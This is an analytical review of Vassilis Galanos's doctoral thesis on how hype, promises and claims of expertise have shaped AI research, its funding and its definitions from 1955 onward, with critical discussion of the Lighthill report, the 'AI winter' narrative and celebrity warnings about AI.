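# Vassilis Galanos's doctoral research on expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence

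## What the thesis asks, and the theory and evidence it uses

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the doctoral thesis that Vassilis Galanos wrote at the University of Edinburgh. Galanos is a scholar of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology take shape in society and affect it. The thesis is about the promises and fears that researchers, companies, journalists and politicians have voiced about the future of artificial intelligence since 1955, when four researchers in the United States used the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal. Galanos asks how this talk affects AI research, its funding and even its definition. Galanos also asks why some people are considered credible when they speak about AI's future while others, who may know the machines far better, go unheard.

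Gill Haddow and Robin Williams supervised the thesis. Shannon Vallor was the internal examiner and Kornelia Konrad the external examiner. Konrad helped develop the sociology of expectations, which Galanos uses throughout. Galanos was a self-funded student and signed the declaration of authorship in February 2022. The final version is dated 2023.

The project grew out of Galanos's observation, around 2016, that the people who write the code and build the robots, whom Galanos calls AI specialists, barely figured in the public debate about AI. Newspapers and government documents were full of talk about AI, and public figures such as the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk were warning of catastrophe. Galanos at first wanted to know what the specialists thought would happen. Over the following years, the aim narrowed to the more tractable question of how everyday research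 and the expectations surrounding it affect each other.

Chapter 2 divides that aim into three questions. How do swings between enthusiasm and disappointment affect how practitioners define and fund AI, and how they see it regulated? Do commentators who have never built an AI system influence the plans of people who build them? And what can we learn about the field's latest rebranding from the history of its definitions and promises? The influence of outside commentators is probably the hardest of these to establish, because scientists seldom record which headline led them to rewrite a grant application.

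### How a promise turns into an obligation

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future affect what people fund, build and regulate now. Scholars from several disciplines formed the Expectations Network around this subject in 2002, according to its *About the network*. Brown and Michael (2003) argued in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet demonstrate its value but it still needs investment. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) later used the field's name in the title of a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

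The thesis's central term is "performative". A performative statement helps bring about a state of affairs rather than just describing one. Brigitte Nerlich (2017) explains on a University of Nottingham blog that when people picture the future in a certain way, they set off actions in the present, such as investments, that bring that future nearer. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a confident forecast about hydrogen cars can change how many engineers work on them.

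The mechanism is called the promise-requirement cycle. Van Lente (1993) made it the central claim of a doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, and Borup and Konrad (2004) describe its steps in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*. Someone vaguely sketches a possible world. Others take an interest and want to know what the technology would have to do, so the sketch becomes a list of functions. People use the list to justify what Borup and Konrad call a protected space, meaning a budget and a project in which people can work on the promise before it has to earn anything. The project yields results and new promises, and the cycle starts over. After enough rounds, the gap between the promise and the working technology may shrink, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

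People can feel obliged by a promise that somebody else made, partly because an untested claim about the future is hard to refute by argument alone. In a passage that Galanos quotes from *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, Van Lente (2012) says that the only reliable way to check the claim is to try to achieve it. Competition adds to the pressure. In a race like the worldwide one for high-definition television, which Van Lente's 1993 thesis used as an illustration, no government can be sure that the promise is true, but each can see the others spending. Galanos's own example from computing is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling at a steady pace, which the industry came to treat as a law that firms had to keep up with.

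Expectations also differ in scope. Van Lente separates broad, long-term visions from specific, short-term statements, and Konrad similarly distinguishes collective expectations from those of a particular actor. Broad and specific expectations support each other. A researcher who wants money for a program that reads X-rays can appeal to the general belief that AI will transform medicine, and if the program works, it becomes another example in support of that belief. Borup and Konrad found something like a hierarchy of expectations in information technology, with local visions following the general ones. Once enough people have repeated a general expectation, it is no longer attributed to anyone in particular. Officials can then cite it in formal decisions as a plain fact about the future, and there is no author to hold to account if it fails.

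Borup and Konrad describe hype-disappointment cycles, in which expectations build, lose their influence more or less suddenly, and sometimes return in the same or an altered form. Galanos accepts that such collapses happen but disputes specialists' usual account of them as "AI winters". The thesis uses "hype" to mean shared, exaggerated talk about a technology, whether hopeful or fearful. Galanos argues that hype plays a part in how technologies develop and can be harmful or useful.

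Galanos borrows terms for those who make promises about a technology and those who choose among them from *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies* (Bakker, van Lente and Meeus, 2011). The paper studies metal hydrides, materials that can store hydrogen on board a car. Its starting point is that the price and performance of a technology at this early stage have not stabilised, so they cannot yet settle which option is best, and people compete with expectations instead. Enactors develop an option and promote it. Selectors, such as funding agencies and firms, compare the rival promises and choose among them. The two meet in arenas, such as a scientific conference, a ministry or the press.

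Enactors criticise rival options as well as promoting their own, as Bakker (2011), in *Competing expectations*, found in the case of the hydrogen car. Selectors look for signs of credibility. *Credible expectations* (2012), a study of the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme, lists three parts of a believable promise: a record of recent progress, a path towards better performance, and an end target that meets a need of society. Competing options offer the same kinds of argument and appeal to the same needs, so selectors cannot choose between them on these grounds alone. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out that promoters must present a technology as radically new for it to seem worth backing, yet credibility rests on experience, which a radically new technology cannot have.

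The effects of a disappointment depend on what people built while expectations were high. *Technological hype and disappointment* (Bakker and Budde, 2012) reports that the end of the hydrogen hype hurt most where nobody had turned those expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. This finding fits Galanos's aim of judging hype over decades.

### Expertise, and how Galanos joins it to expectations

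The other half of the theory comes from the studies of expertise and experience, a research programme begun by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. Galanos says that STS scholars had earlier tried to break down the ranking of experts above lay people, because communities without credentials turned out to have practical knowledge that influenced science. But if expertise is everywhere, people with vested interests or false beliefs can claim it too. Collins and Evans responded in 2002 by calling for a much closer look at who has the right to be called an expert.

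They argue that people gain expertise through socialisation, by becoming members of a group that has it. Some expert domains are small and esoteric, while others, such as speaking a language, include nearly everyone. Domains also overlap and sit inside one another. Their political worry is that expertise disappears if democratic opinion settles every question, and democracy disappears if experts do.

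Galanos finds this programme too narrow for AI in one respect. Collins and Evans focus mostly on the hierarchy between core scientists and lay citizens, and they assess people individually. They lack adequate terms for groups that draw on different sources of expertise, such as the roboticists, philosophers, generals and newspaper columnists who may all take part in a dispute about AI policy. Galanos uses the arenas to fill this gap, and adds the term "expanding expert" for a scientist who uses prestige won in one field to speak for another.

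Galanos also says that both traditions have produced few studies that follow a case over a long period. This is largely fair, although Chapter 2 lists six such studies of expectations, on subjects that include biomass gasification from the 1970s to 2015 and British smart meters, and Joly and Le Renard have since written on the past futures of technological promises. Galanos adds a study of a larger object. A smart meter remains recognisable as one for twenty years, but the meaning of "AI" has changed so much since 1955 that a history of its promises must also cover its definitions.

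The two theories connect because expertise and expectations reinforce each other. Credentials make a prediction believable, and a prediction that many people believe makes its author look like an expert. Galanos sets this out as a grid, with everyday practice on one side and grand narratives on the other. Everyday practice includes researchers overstating grant proposals or relabelling old skills to match the fashion, while the grand narratives include national strategies, famous technologists and science fiction. Galanos complains that the grand narratives have an advantage, because a sweeping statement about the future is easier to follow than an account of labelling data and testing software.

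From the fieldwork Galanos then derived a model with three parts:

- **Conceptualisation** covers the ways people define and describe AI.
- **Promise** covers the promissory environment, which is to say all the promises, hopes and fears surrounding the field at a given time.
- **Motivation** covers the reasons people have for working on AI, from curiosity to commercial or military interest, and their strategies for getting money.

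Each part shapes the other two. For example, a funder who wants practical products rewards researchers who describe AI as a set of applications. That description changes what the public expects, and the new expectations guide the next funding call. Galanos originally had a fourth part, regulation, with its own chapter, but cut it for lack of space. Galanos's University of Stirling profile still lists the thesis under a longer title ending in "and Policy". The cut matters because one of the research questions mentions policy and much of chapter 1 is about it.

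Since every part of the model influences every other, it is hard to imagine a finding that would contradict it, and the model does not predict which influence will be strongest. It is better read as a checklist for anyone who hears a new definition of AI, with a reminder to ask who is seeking money and what they have promised.

### A shop robot and its press

A story Galanos tells in chapter 1 is a good test of this vocabulary. Two researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh recounted it in separate conversations. The university's Interaction Lab had programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot that recognises facial expressions and to some extent responds to them, to help supermarket customers, and the local shop Margiotta agreed to a pilot. The robot had been trained on thousands of items, but in the shop it couldn't converse over the background noise and hardly moved, and many customers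 who were delighted at first came to find it uncomfortable. After a week the owners asked the university to collect it. The researchers found the result useful because they had gone there for feedback.

On 21 January 2018, *Herald Scotland* published a report that Galanos considers balanced, under a headline that did not mention the robot's withdrawal. By 07:30 the next morning, *Scottish Business Insider* had described the robot as "hired" and then "fired". The *Mirror* reported at 10:39 that the robot had scared human customers. *The Times* published its own version at noon, and the *Telegraph* reported at 14:00 that "Fabio the robot" had been sacked. At 14:18, the *Guardian* published an opinion piece about droids in the National Health Service.

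The Heriot-Watt researchers were enactors here, and they claimed only that a robot like this might help shoppers and that a trial would show whether it could. The shop's owners were selectors, and they judged the robot on what it did in front of them. In the press, which was another arena, a sacked robot was more newsworthy than a pilot that had produced some feedback. The *Guardian* headline turned a specific expectation about one machine in one shop into a general one about robots in public services. The robot's manufacturer complained to the researchers about the bad publicity, even though they had promised very little.

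Galanos attributes the "fired" storyline to the mood of the time, and both informants agree. Three months earlier, Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, and people were talking about robots as holders of rights, and so of jobs. This explanation may be right, although newspapers could easily have joked about a sacked robot without that precedent. Anyone can check the headlines, but the account of what happened inside the shop comes from roboticists, who had their own reasons to see the week as an instructive experiment. Even by their account, the robot made customers uneasy and left early, so the newspapers exaggerated something that had happened.

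### The documents and the interviews

Other researchers have applied the sociology of expectations to AI. Kerr, Barry and Kelleher read public documents and surveyed members of the public for *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*. Galanos combined documents with interviews of people who build AI.

The documentary part fills chapter 3 and covers 1955 to 2021. It began as an ordinary literature review, and grew when Galanos noticed that most histories of AI are written by enthusiasts or practitioners, who tell a rather straight story of technical progress. Galanos used published histories, government reports, journalism and computer scientists' reminiscences on institutional web pages to arrange definitions and promises by date. The result is a rereading of this history, and Galanos does not claim to have found new facts. Some of the record was lost in 2002,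 when a fire destroyed Edinburgh's AI library, with about 5,000 books and 35,000 research papers.

Galanos approached 50 people for interviews and spoke to 25; one declined and 24 never answered. Nineteen of the interviewees belonged to an anonymised centre for AI and robotics run jointly by two universities in the same British city. The other six came mostly through recommendations. Access depended on two insiders, one of whom Galanos met through an introduction at a funeral. The interviewees' specialities ranged from theorem proving and computer vision to marine robotics and video game graphics. Four of the 25 were women. Sixteen reported strong connections to industry. Three remembered the British funding collapse of the 1970s, and seven remembered the one in the 1990s. The abstract dates the interviews to 2017–2019, but according to the method chapter they continued into 2020.

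The interviews were semi-structured, so Galanos had a list of topics but let people wander. They moved from the interviewee's own work to definitions of AI, its history and its promises, and then to ethics and policy. Galanos also attended almost a hundred AI events, and counts the notes, pamphlets and chance conversations from them as part of the evidence. The interview transcripts came to over 500 pages. Galanos started to code them with NVivo, a program for tagging and comparing passages, but gave up strict coding because the interviewees expressed themselves too differently to fit fixed categories. Galanos then turned to thematic analysis, reading for recurring themes and letting them change as material accumulated. The thesis includes long extracts so that readers can judge the interpretation.

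That is a reasonable way to find out what range of views exists, but it cannot show how common any of them is, even among British academics, and Galanos chose the extracts. Interviewees could correct their transcripts, on the ground that the study needed well-considered opinions more than spontaneous ones. This choice deserves more doubt than chapter 2 gives it. It is sensible for a definition of AI, but for a question such as whether a scientist exaggerates to win grants, the spontaneous answer may well be better evidence, and the right to revise it could have made the sample look more careful than it is. Anonymity works against this by encouraging candour, and at least one interviewee pointed at the recorder to confirm they would be anonymous before saying something delicate.

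Galanos acknowledges gaps in the interviews. Nearly all the interviewees were academics in Britain, so the companies and military projects that produce much of the talk about AI are described mainly by university researchers who work with them. Silicon Valley, with its venture capital and its own habits of making promises, is absent. So are the workers who clean and label the data used to train AI systems, many of whom live outside Europe and North America. None of the interviewees would identify as Black. Galanos argues that the historical chapter makes up for some of these gaps and makes the findings general enough. The chapter can do this for claims about how funders and governments have behaved over the decades, but much less for claims about what AI specialists think.

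The fieldwork also ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the interviewees were describing earlier hype. Chapter 1 does mention ChatGPT, in a line that Galanos must have added after signing the declaration.

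## Why the thesis doubts the story of AI winters

Galanos calls the usual boom-and-bust history of AI a convenient fable. In that history, researchers promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, failed to build them, and lost much of their funding in the 1970s. In the 1980s they promised programs that would match human experts, fell short again, and lost their backers around 1990. People in the field call these collapses in trust and funding "AI winters".

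Chapter 3 of the thesis divides the same decades into three periods of hype (1955–1975, 1980–1998, and 2009 onwards), with two "waiting games" between them, in the late 1970s and from 1999 to 2008. Galanos takes this term from Bakker and Budde and uses it for periods when work continues without hype. On this account, researchers kept improving their programs during both waiting games, often under other names, while philosophers, artists and popular writers kept the idea of AI in circulation. Hype therefore moved from one social group to another instead of disappearing.

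Galanos rightly advises caution about the dates. The late-1970s waiting game roughly matches the first winter of the usual story, but the winter around 1990 falls in the middle of a period that Galanos counts as hype.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, approached Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for fluid dynamics, about reviewing work on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the survey the council published in 1973, Lighthill was open about being an outsider and offered a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

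Lighthill divided the field into three categories. A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people at specific tasks, C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, and B was the "bridge" between them, which mostly meant building robots. As the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) recounts, Lighthill saw real gains from factory automation and from computer use in psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering a million sequences, and a program that knows more about the world has more options to combine.

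The report hit Edinburgh hardest, because it was Britain's leading centre for AI. Researchers left for the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later set off the boom of the 2010s, finished his doctorate there in the aftermath, could not find a job, and also went abroad.

Galanos takes the episode as evidence that outsiders shaped the field. Lighthill's alphabet is the earliest deliberate definition of AI that Galanos could find, so a critic from another discipline defined the subject while condemning much of it. John McCarthy, who proposed the name "artificial intelligence", had wanted to get away from the study of automata, but Lighthill's definition brought robots back into the subject.

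The archives support part of this. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave early direction to a report that looked independent. He also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so his verdict on AI came partly from a general view of science. By McCarthy's later account, he objected in a public debate that people had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

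But Agar also found that Lighthill's map of AI closely resembles one that Donald Michie, a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, had drawn for the same council in 1964. Michie's version already had an A and a C, with a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly. If so, Lighthill reached his verdict using an insider's categories, and his contribution as an outsider was much smaller than Galanos claims.

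Insiders may also have helped bring about the review. Jim Howe, an Edinburgh AI pioneer, recalled that the council ordered it after hearing how badly the senior researchers there got on. Galanos infers that the council, as a selector, was judging the researchers' behaviour as well as their technology. Lighthill, who had an obvious interest in seeing his report favourably, even maintained in 1982 that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

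### The late 1970s

Galanos finds that much AI research continued during the supposed AI winters. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford and others were developing expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge and apply it to a narrow problem such as medical diagnosis. In 1979 Richard Sutton began work on what became reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward.

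Meanwhile, books about AI found general readers. The art curator Jasia Reichardt published *Robots: Fact, Fiction, Prediction* in 1978, and Aaron Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* came out the same year. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* followed in 1979, won a Pulitzer Prize and popularised the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people stop calling a program AI once it works, AI's record will include its failures but not its successes.

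However, a handful of titles can't show that public interest grew. That would require sales figures or a count of books across the decade. Sloman and Hofstadter are also awkward examples of hype passing to outsiders, since both worked close to AI research. The pattern is weaker the second time. Galanos describes 1999–2008 as the most obscure period for the term "AI", because the internet had taken over the public's attention. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil were still predicting superhuman machines, but AI hardly became more popular in this period.

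### The race of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation programme, a ten-year plan to build computers that could draw inferences and interact flexibly with people. Japanese companies were then winning markets in cars, cameras and stereos, so the announcement caused alarm abroad. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book urging Americans to respond. McCorduck estimated that it sold about half a million copies, including pirated ones. Feigenbaum also warned Congress in almost the same words.

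Robert Kahn of DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the alarm to secure funding. His colleague Robert Cooper doubted that Japan's computers would repeat the success of its cars, because the programme concentrated on the Japanese language, but he saw that the threat could attract new money. The promise became an obligation even for people who only half believed it, and DARPA spent $1 billion on the resulting Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993.

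Kahn wanted to develop fast chips, new computer architectures and AI in parallel and combine them into one system. Companies at the time built each expert system from scratch, but Kahn also promised a general-purpose one, an empty "shell" that users could fill with knowledge of any subject. The company Teknowledge received almost $2 million to work on it.

The parts were never combined into an integrated system. Computer vision disappointed and nobody produced the universal shell, but speech recognition and language processing advanced, and Teknowledge's software found uses in industry. Galanos reasonably suggests that historians who look for the integrated system report a collapse, while those who look at the components report a success.

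Britain answered Japan with the Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. Its officials largely avoided the label "AI" and wrote about "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" instead. Even Lighthill approved, because the work had direct links to industry. The programme's director, Brian Oakley, later said that if Lighthill's report was paradise lost for the AI community, Alvey was paradise regained. So AI researchers got the money, but if the projects disappointed, nobody would count them as another failure of AI.

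Galanos takes Alvey's better reputation as a sign that changing a name can improve a reputation. But Galanos also reports that confidential sources outside the interview sample said a key figure had covered up the programme's failure by writing a kinder assessment. If they were right, someone managed Alvey's reputation, which is therefore poor evidence of whether the research prospered.

Galanos's other evidence against a slump around 1990 is a US Commerce Department estimate that the world market for AI systems was worth about $900 million in 1993, with the United States accounting for 60% of it. The figure shows that businesses were still buying AI, but one year's sales can't show whether the market had shrunk. Companies can also go on selling old expert systems long after investors have stopped funding new research.

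### Could a warning bring on a winter?

As far as Galanos could establish, the term "AI winter" first appeared in print in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel at a 1984 conference. In it, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapses, Japan gives up, every start-up fails and funding runs out. He added, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He did not think this likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

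Galanos suggests that the fear may have been self-fulfilling. Researchers who expect funders to turn against AI may take the word out of their proposals and describe their work as informatics or pattern recognition. Funders and journalists then see fewer projects called AI and conclude that the field is shrinking, which gives researchers another reason to avoid the name. AI can therefore appear to decline even if the same people keep doing the same work.

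That could happen, but Galanos offers no case of a funder cutting a budget or a researcher renaming a project because of the panel. British officials were already avoiding the label by 1983. The AI business also had ordinary problems that would have hurt it whatever anyone said in 1984. The panellist Roger Schank complained that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject, and predicted that executives would blame AI when those groups produced little. The unsigned web history A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* adds that expert systems became hard to maintain as their rules multiplied, and that cheaper workstations undercut the specialised computers that AI companies sold.

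A public warning can also have the opposite effect, by persuading people to promise less. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the same panel that he expected government funding to continue. Fear of a winter was therefore one of several opinions in the room, and is easy to overrate now because the phrase caught on.

### From a science to a set of products

Galanos also argues that, over the decades, funders and assessors turned AI from a science of intelligence into a set of applied technologies. This argument doesn't depend on whether the winters happened.

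The 1955 funding proposal started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, another of the proposal's four signatories, was still calling AI a science. By then the pressure for usable results had begun. A 1966 report for the US government had attacked machine translation for its poor results, and the Mansfield Amendment soon restricted military research money to projects with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

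The effect on researchers shows in their recollections. Allen Newell said that in the 1960s his group described its plans to DARPA only in general terms and then spent the money as it thought right. Larry Roberts, a DARPA manager, recalled that after the amendment the agency wrote its submissions to Congress to emphasise possible impact and leave out theory. Kahn's 1983 plan went further by starting with military applications, working out which "intelligent functions" they required, and designing the computers around those functions, so the intended use determined what would count as intelligence.

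Galanos follows the change into recent policy. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development described AI as a general-purpose technology. That year the European Commission's expert group still described AI as both a kind of system and a scientific discipline, but the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law defined an AI system as software and omitted the scientific discipline from the definition.

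The American evidence is stronger than the European definition because it includes people explaining how they changed what they wrote to get money. A law about products has to define products, and the officials who drafted the European one may have had no opinion about the science. Funders weren't the only influence. Schank was already complaining in 1984 that nobody wanted to do science any more, and he blamed start-ups and corporate jobs that were easier than running a university laboratory. The older meaning has also survived among researchers, since some of Galanos's senior interviewees defined AI in Minsky's words without mentioning him.

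### Were the winters real?

Part of this dispute is about what "winter" means. Galanos grants that the 1970s winter was real "in terms of AI funding". This concedes much of the usual story, since most people who talk about AI winters mean a loss of funding. Public interest, such as the sales of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, didn't help a researcher who lost a post in 1974. Galanos still makes a useful point that a fall in funding doesn't show that research stopped or that the public lost interest.

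The claim that the 1970s winter was confined to one region is too strong. Muehlhauser (2016) compared several histories in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found that they disagree. Some date the first winter to around 1973, when DARPA reduced its spending on AI and Lighthill's report came out. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that the US government cancelled all funding for machine translation after the 1966 report, and that money for neural networks almost disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, however, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The United States seems to have had deep cuts in particular branches and a push towards applied work, while Britain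 had a more general collapse. Galanos describes both the translation report and the Mansfield Amendment, so the thesis itself contains evidence against a purely British winter.

That same textbook is among Galanos's weaker pieces of evidence. Russell and Norvig first published it in 1995, and Galanos thinks it unlikely that anyone would have prepared such an influential book during a devastating slump. But universities keep teaching in lean years, so authors can write a textbook without a research boom. The book's influence, which Galanos measures at nearly 40,000 citations, mostly came later.

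The best argument for continuity is that important work went on under other names. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a three-page article on backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing their errors backwards through them. Neither that article nor the 2009 papers that introduced ImageNet mention AI. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which Hinton's group showed how well backpropagation worked in 2012.

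This evidence needs careful handling too. *An introduction to the history of AI* observes that early symbolic programs, expert systems and machine learning seem to have very little in common. People now count neural networks as AI because they succeeded. If historians can add whatever later succeeded to a field's history, no field will ever appear to have declined. The unsigned *A History of AI* gives a better account by including both sides. It describes the late-1980s collapse as a dispersal, in which researchers took their ideas into neighbouring fields, but it also cites Usama Fayyad's recollection that when he finished his doctorate in AI in 1991, no company would hire anyone from the field.

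Galanos's interviews give some support to the relabelling account. A key figure in the field backed up what the documents suggest about Alvey's avoidance of the term "artificial intelligence", and Galanos observes that scientists who avoided using it for their work after Lighthill may now use it freely. Many interviewees traced the present boom to smartphones, whose users supplied the data needed to train algorithms. This fits the idea that the conditions for the boom developed while everyone was excited about the internet. The interviews are less useful for establishing what happened in the 1970s, since few interviewees remembered that period and British researchers count the winters differently from others.

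Muehlhauser also supports Galanos's point that the booms differed from one another. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some leading researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling narrow expert systems. He found that people often exaggerate the early promises. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, the year Lighthill submitted his report, only 27% expected human-level computing within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

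Yet Muehlhauser also concluded that the early optimism had plainly failed, and that most AI researchers knew it by the early to mid-1970s. Galanos tends to stress the outsiders who judged AI, but the researchers had also reached a fairly gloomy judgement.

### No third winter so far

The winter story was shaping expectations while Galanos did the research. In 2015 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that exaggerated claims could easily lead to another winter. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limitations of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, and suggested that the field might stall.

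No new AI winter had begun by December 2026. The long boom can't refute the thesis's main argument, because Galanos does not judge whether anyone can fulfil AI's promises. A forecast can change funding and research plans whether or not it comes true.

Galanos's refusal to judge the promises fits awkwardly with the word "hype", because calling talk exaggerated is already a judgement about how things will turn out. In Chapter 3, Galanos quotes a 2017 market forecast that direct revenue from AI would reach about $36 billion in 2025, and remarks that its curve closely resembles the graphs of people who expect machine intelligence to overtake humanity. The resemblance doesn't show that the forecast was too high. Analysts' estimates from around 2017 for the 2025 market ranged from $644 million to $126 billion, so some of them had to be badly wrong, but nobody could yet tell in which direction.

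People who predicted a third collapse based on those of the 1970s and 1990 have been wrong so far, which favours Galanos's view that the boom-and-bust story is too simple. It is too early to say that a prediction of a third waiting game would also be wrong, because by Galanos's dates the earlier periods of hype lasted 20 and 18 years, and the present one, which began in 2009, has lasted 17.

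## Who counts as an expert on AI

Lighthill judged AI in the 1970s at a research council's request. When Galanos was planning the doctorate, in 2015 and 2016, famous people from outside the field were judging its future uninvited, and newspapers and parliaments paid more attention to them than to the people who build AI systems. Galanos thinks the two sides also meant different things by "AI". A legislator pictures a machine that people either can or can't control, whereas a specialist probably means an approach to some problem in computing. If they meet on an advisory board with a deadline, they don't have time to learn what each other means.

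### From a famous name to a policy report

These famous outsiders are Galanos's "expanding experts", who use prestige won in one field to speak for another. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos follows their warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018. The thesis defines expanding experts as scientists, which fits Hawking, but the article also covers entrepreneurs, so in practice the term applies to almost anyone with prestige from another field.

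The sequence begins on 1 May 2014 when, according to a University of Nottingham blog, Hawking and three co-authors used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. Musk told an interviewer that he invested in AI to keep an eye on a possibly dangerous technology, not for the return. Bill Gates publicly supported the warnings. The press reported all this widely, and by 2016 Hawking's name often appeared in proposals for regulating AI and robots.

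In 2018 the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI might change human thought and values. AI researchers mocked him online. One of them, Oren Etzioni, asked whether Kissinger would like to hear Etzioni's thoughts on the Vietnam War. Politicians were more receptive. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, shared the article as something to get the "intellectual juices flowing".

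Galanos's main evidence of influence on policy is three documents published in October 2016 by the European Parliament, the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons. All three called for close attention to the ethical and legal questions that AI and robots raise, including whether a robot could be a legal person and what might happen if AI got out of control. Galanos found that their authors had consulted few AI specialists, and that the views of prestigious commentators on existential risk had influenced the texts.

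There is stronger evidence that the documents cited these people than that these people changed the recommendations. A citation of Hawking shows that an official had heard of his warning, but showing that it altered a recommendation would require earlier drafts or testimony from the people who wrote them. The recommendations also differed a good deal. The Americans wanted close cooperation between researchers and private industry, the Europeans wanted early regulation, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. The American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, even concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, despite the warnings from Hawking and Musk.

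Corinne Cath and colleagues, who compared the three reports in 2017, had a simpler explanation for their appearance in the same month. They thought the governments had probably worked independently and were responding to the field's revival. Galanos suspects a hidden common cause. It could be the famous warnings or the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The neglect of specialists did not last, and Galanos notes that officials consulted more of them for the House of Lords report of 2018 and through the European Commission's expert group on AI.

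Another weakness in the story of outsiders raising the alarm is that one of Hawking's co-authors in *The Independent* was an AI specialist, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline, which supports Galanos's point about the pull of celebrity. Galanos treats Russell as a specialist who allied himself with a famous outsider, but one could as easily say that Russell had something to warn about and found a co-author people would listen to. Galanos also points out that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made a similar prediction in 1950 about the kind of machines his own field was working on.

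### The evidence behind *Superintelligence*

Bostrom matters to this account because his book gave the warnings an academic source. He had founded one institute for studying such risks and held positions at three others. Galanos takes the spread of these institutes as a sign that "the future" had become a kind of academic currency. He went further in a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, saying that the book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise".

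The surveys Bostrom used to estimate when machines might match people are the obvious test of this charge. Some respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI or the philosophy of AI, and they probably took the idea more seriously than most engineers did. But the surveys also covered the most-cited living AI scientists. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), that group strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought it very difficult to say when. So the belief that such machines were coming, which Bostrom held, was not limited to philosophers.

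A long list of citations doesn't make anyone good at forecasting, and the surveys are weak evidence about dates. But much of the book doesn't depend on dates. It is an argument about what a superhuman machine would do if somebody built one, and a reader can judge that argument without trusting the surveys.

Galanos's master's thesis from 2016–17, listed on the University of Stirling profile, examined negative portrayals of AI and robots in the online press and took a critical approach to the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence. This earlier view is no reason to dismiss the later work, but it may explain why Galanos examines the credentials of people who warn about AI more closely than their arguments.

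### Who is sure of a technology

Galanos argues for listening to specialists because they tend to know what they don't know. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. MacKenzie drew a curve of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work of making it. The makers are uncertain because they have seen what goes wrong. People further away, who use the technology or run the programme that depends on it, are much more confident. Uncertainty rises again among those furthest away or committed to a rival technology. The dip in the middle of the curve is called the "certainty trough".

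While Galanos was arranging the interviews, at least five people replied that they would be glad to help but were "not exactly an AI expert". When Galanos met them, they turned out to know more about AI and robotics than some who had accepted without expressing that doubt.

That fits the trough, but five polite emails are weak evidence. A roboticist who says "I'm not exactly an AI expert" may be describing their job accurately, and academics are often modest in emails to strangers. Also, Galanos, whose training is in information science and sociology, judged how much each sender knew.

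The trough also fits the famous commentators less well than one might expect. In 2016 Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". He was expressing uncertainty, as we would expect from MacKenzie's curve for someone so far from the work. The confident people in the middle would be executives, investors and the market analysts who publish revenue forecasts, so MacKenzie's idea gives Galanos more reason to distrust their claims than Hawking's.

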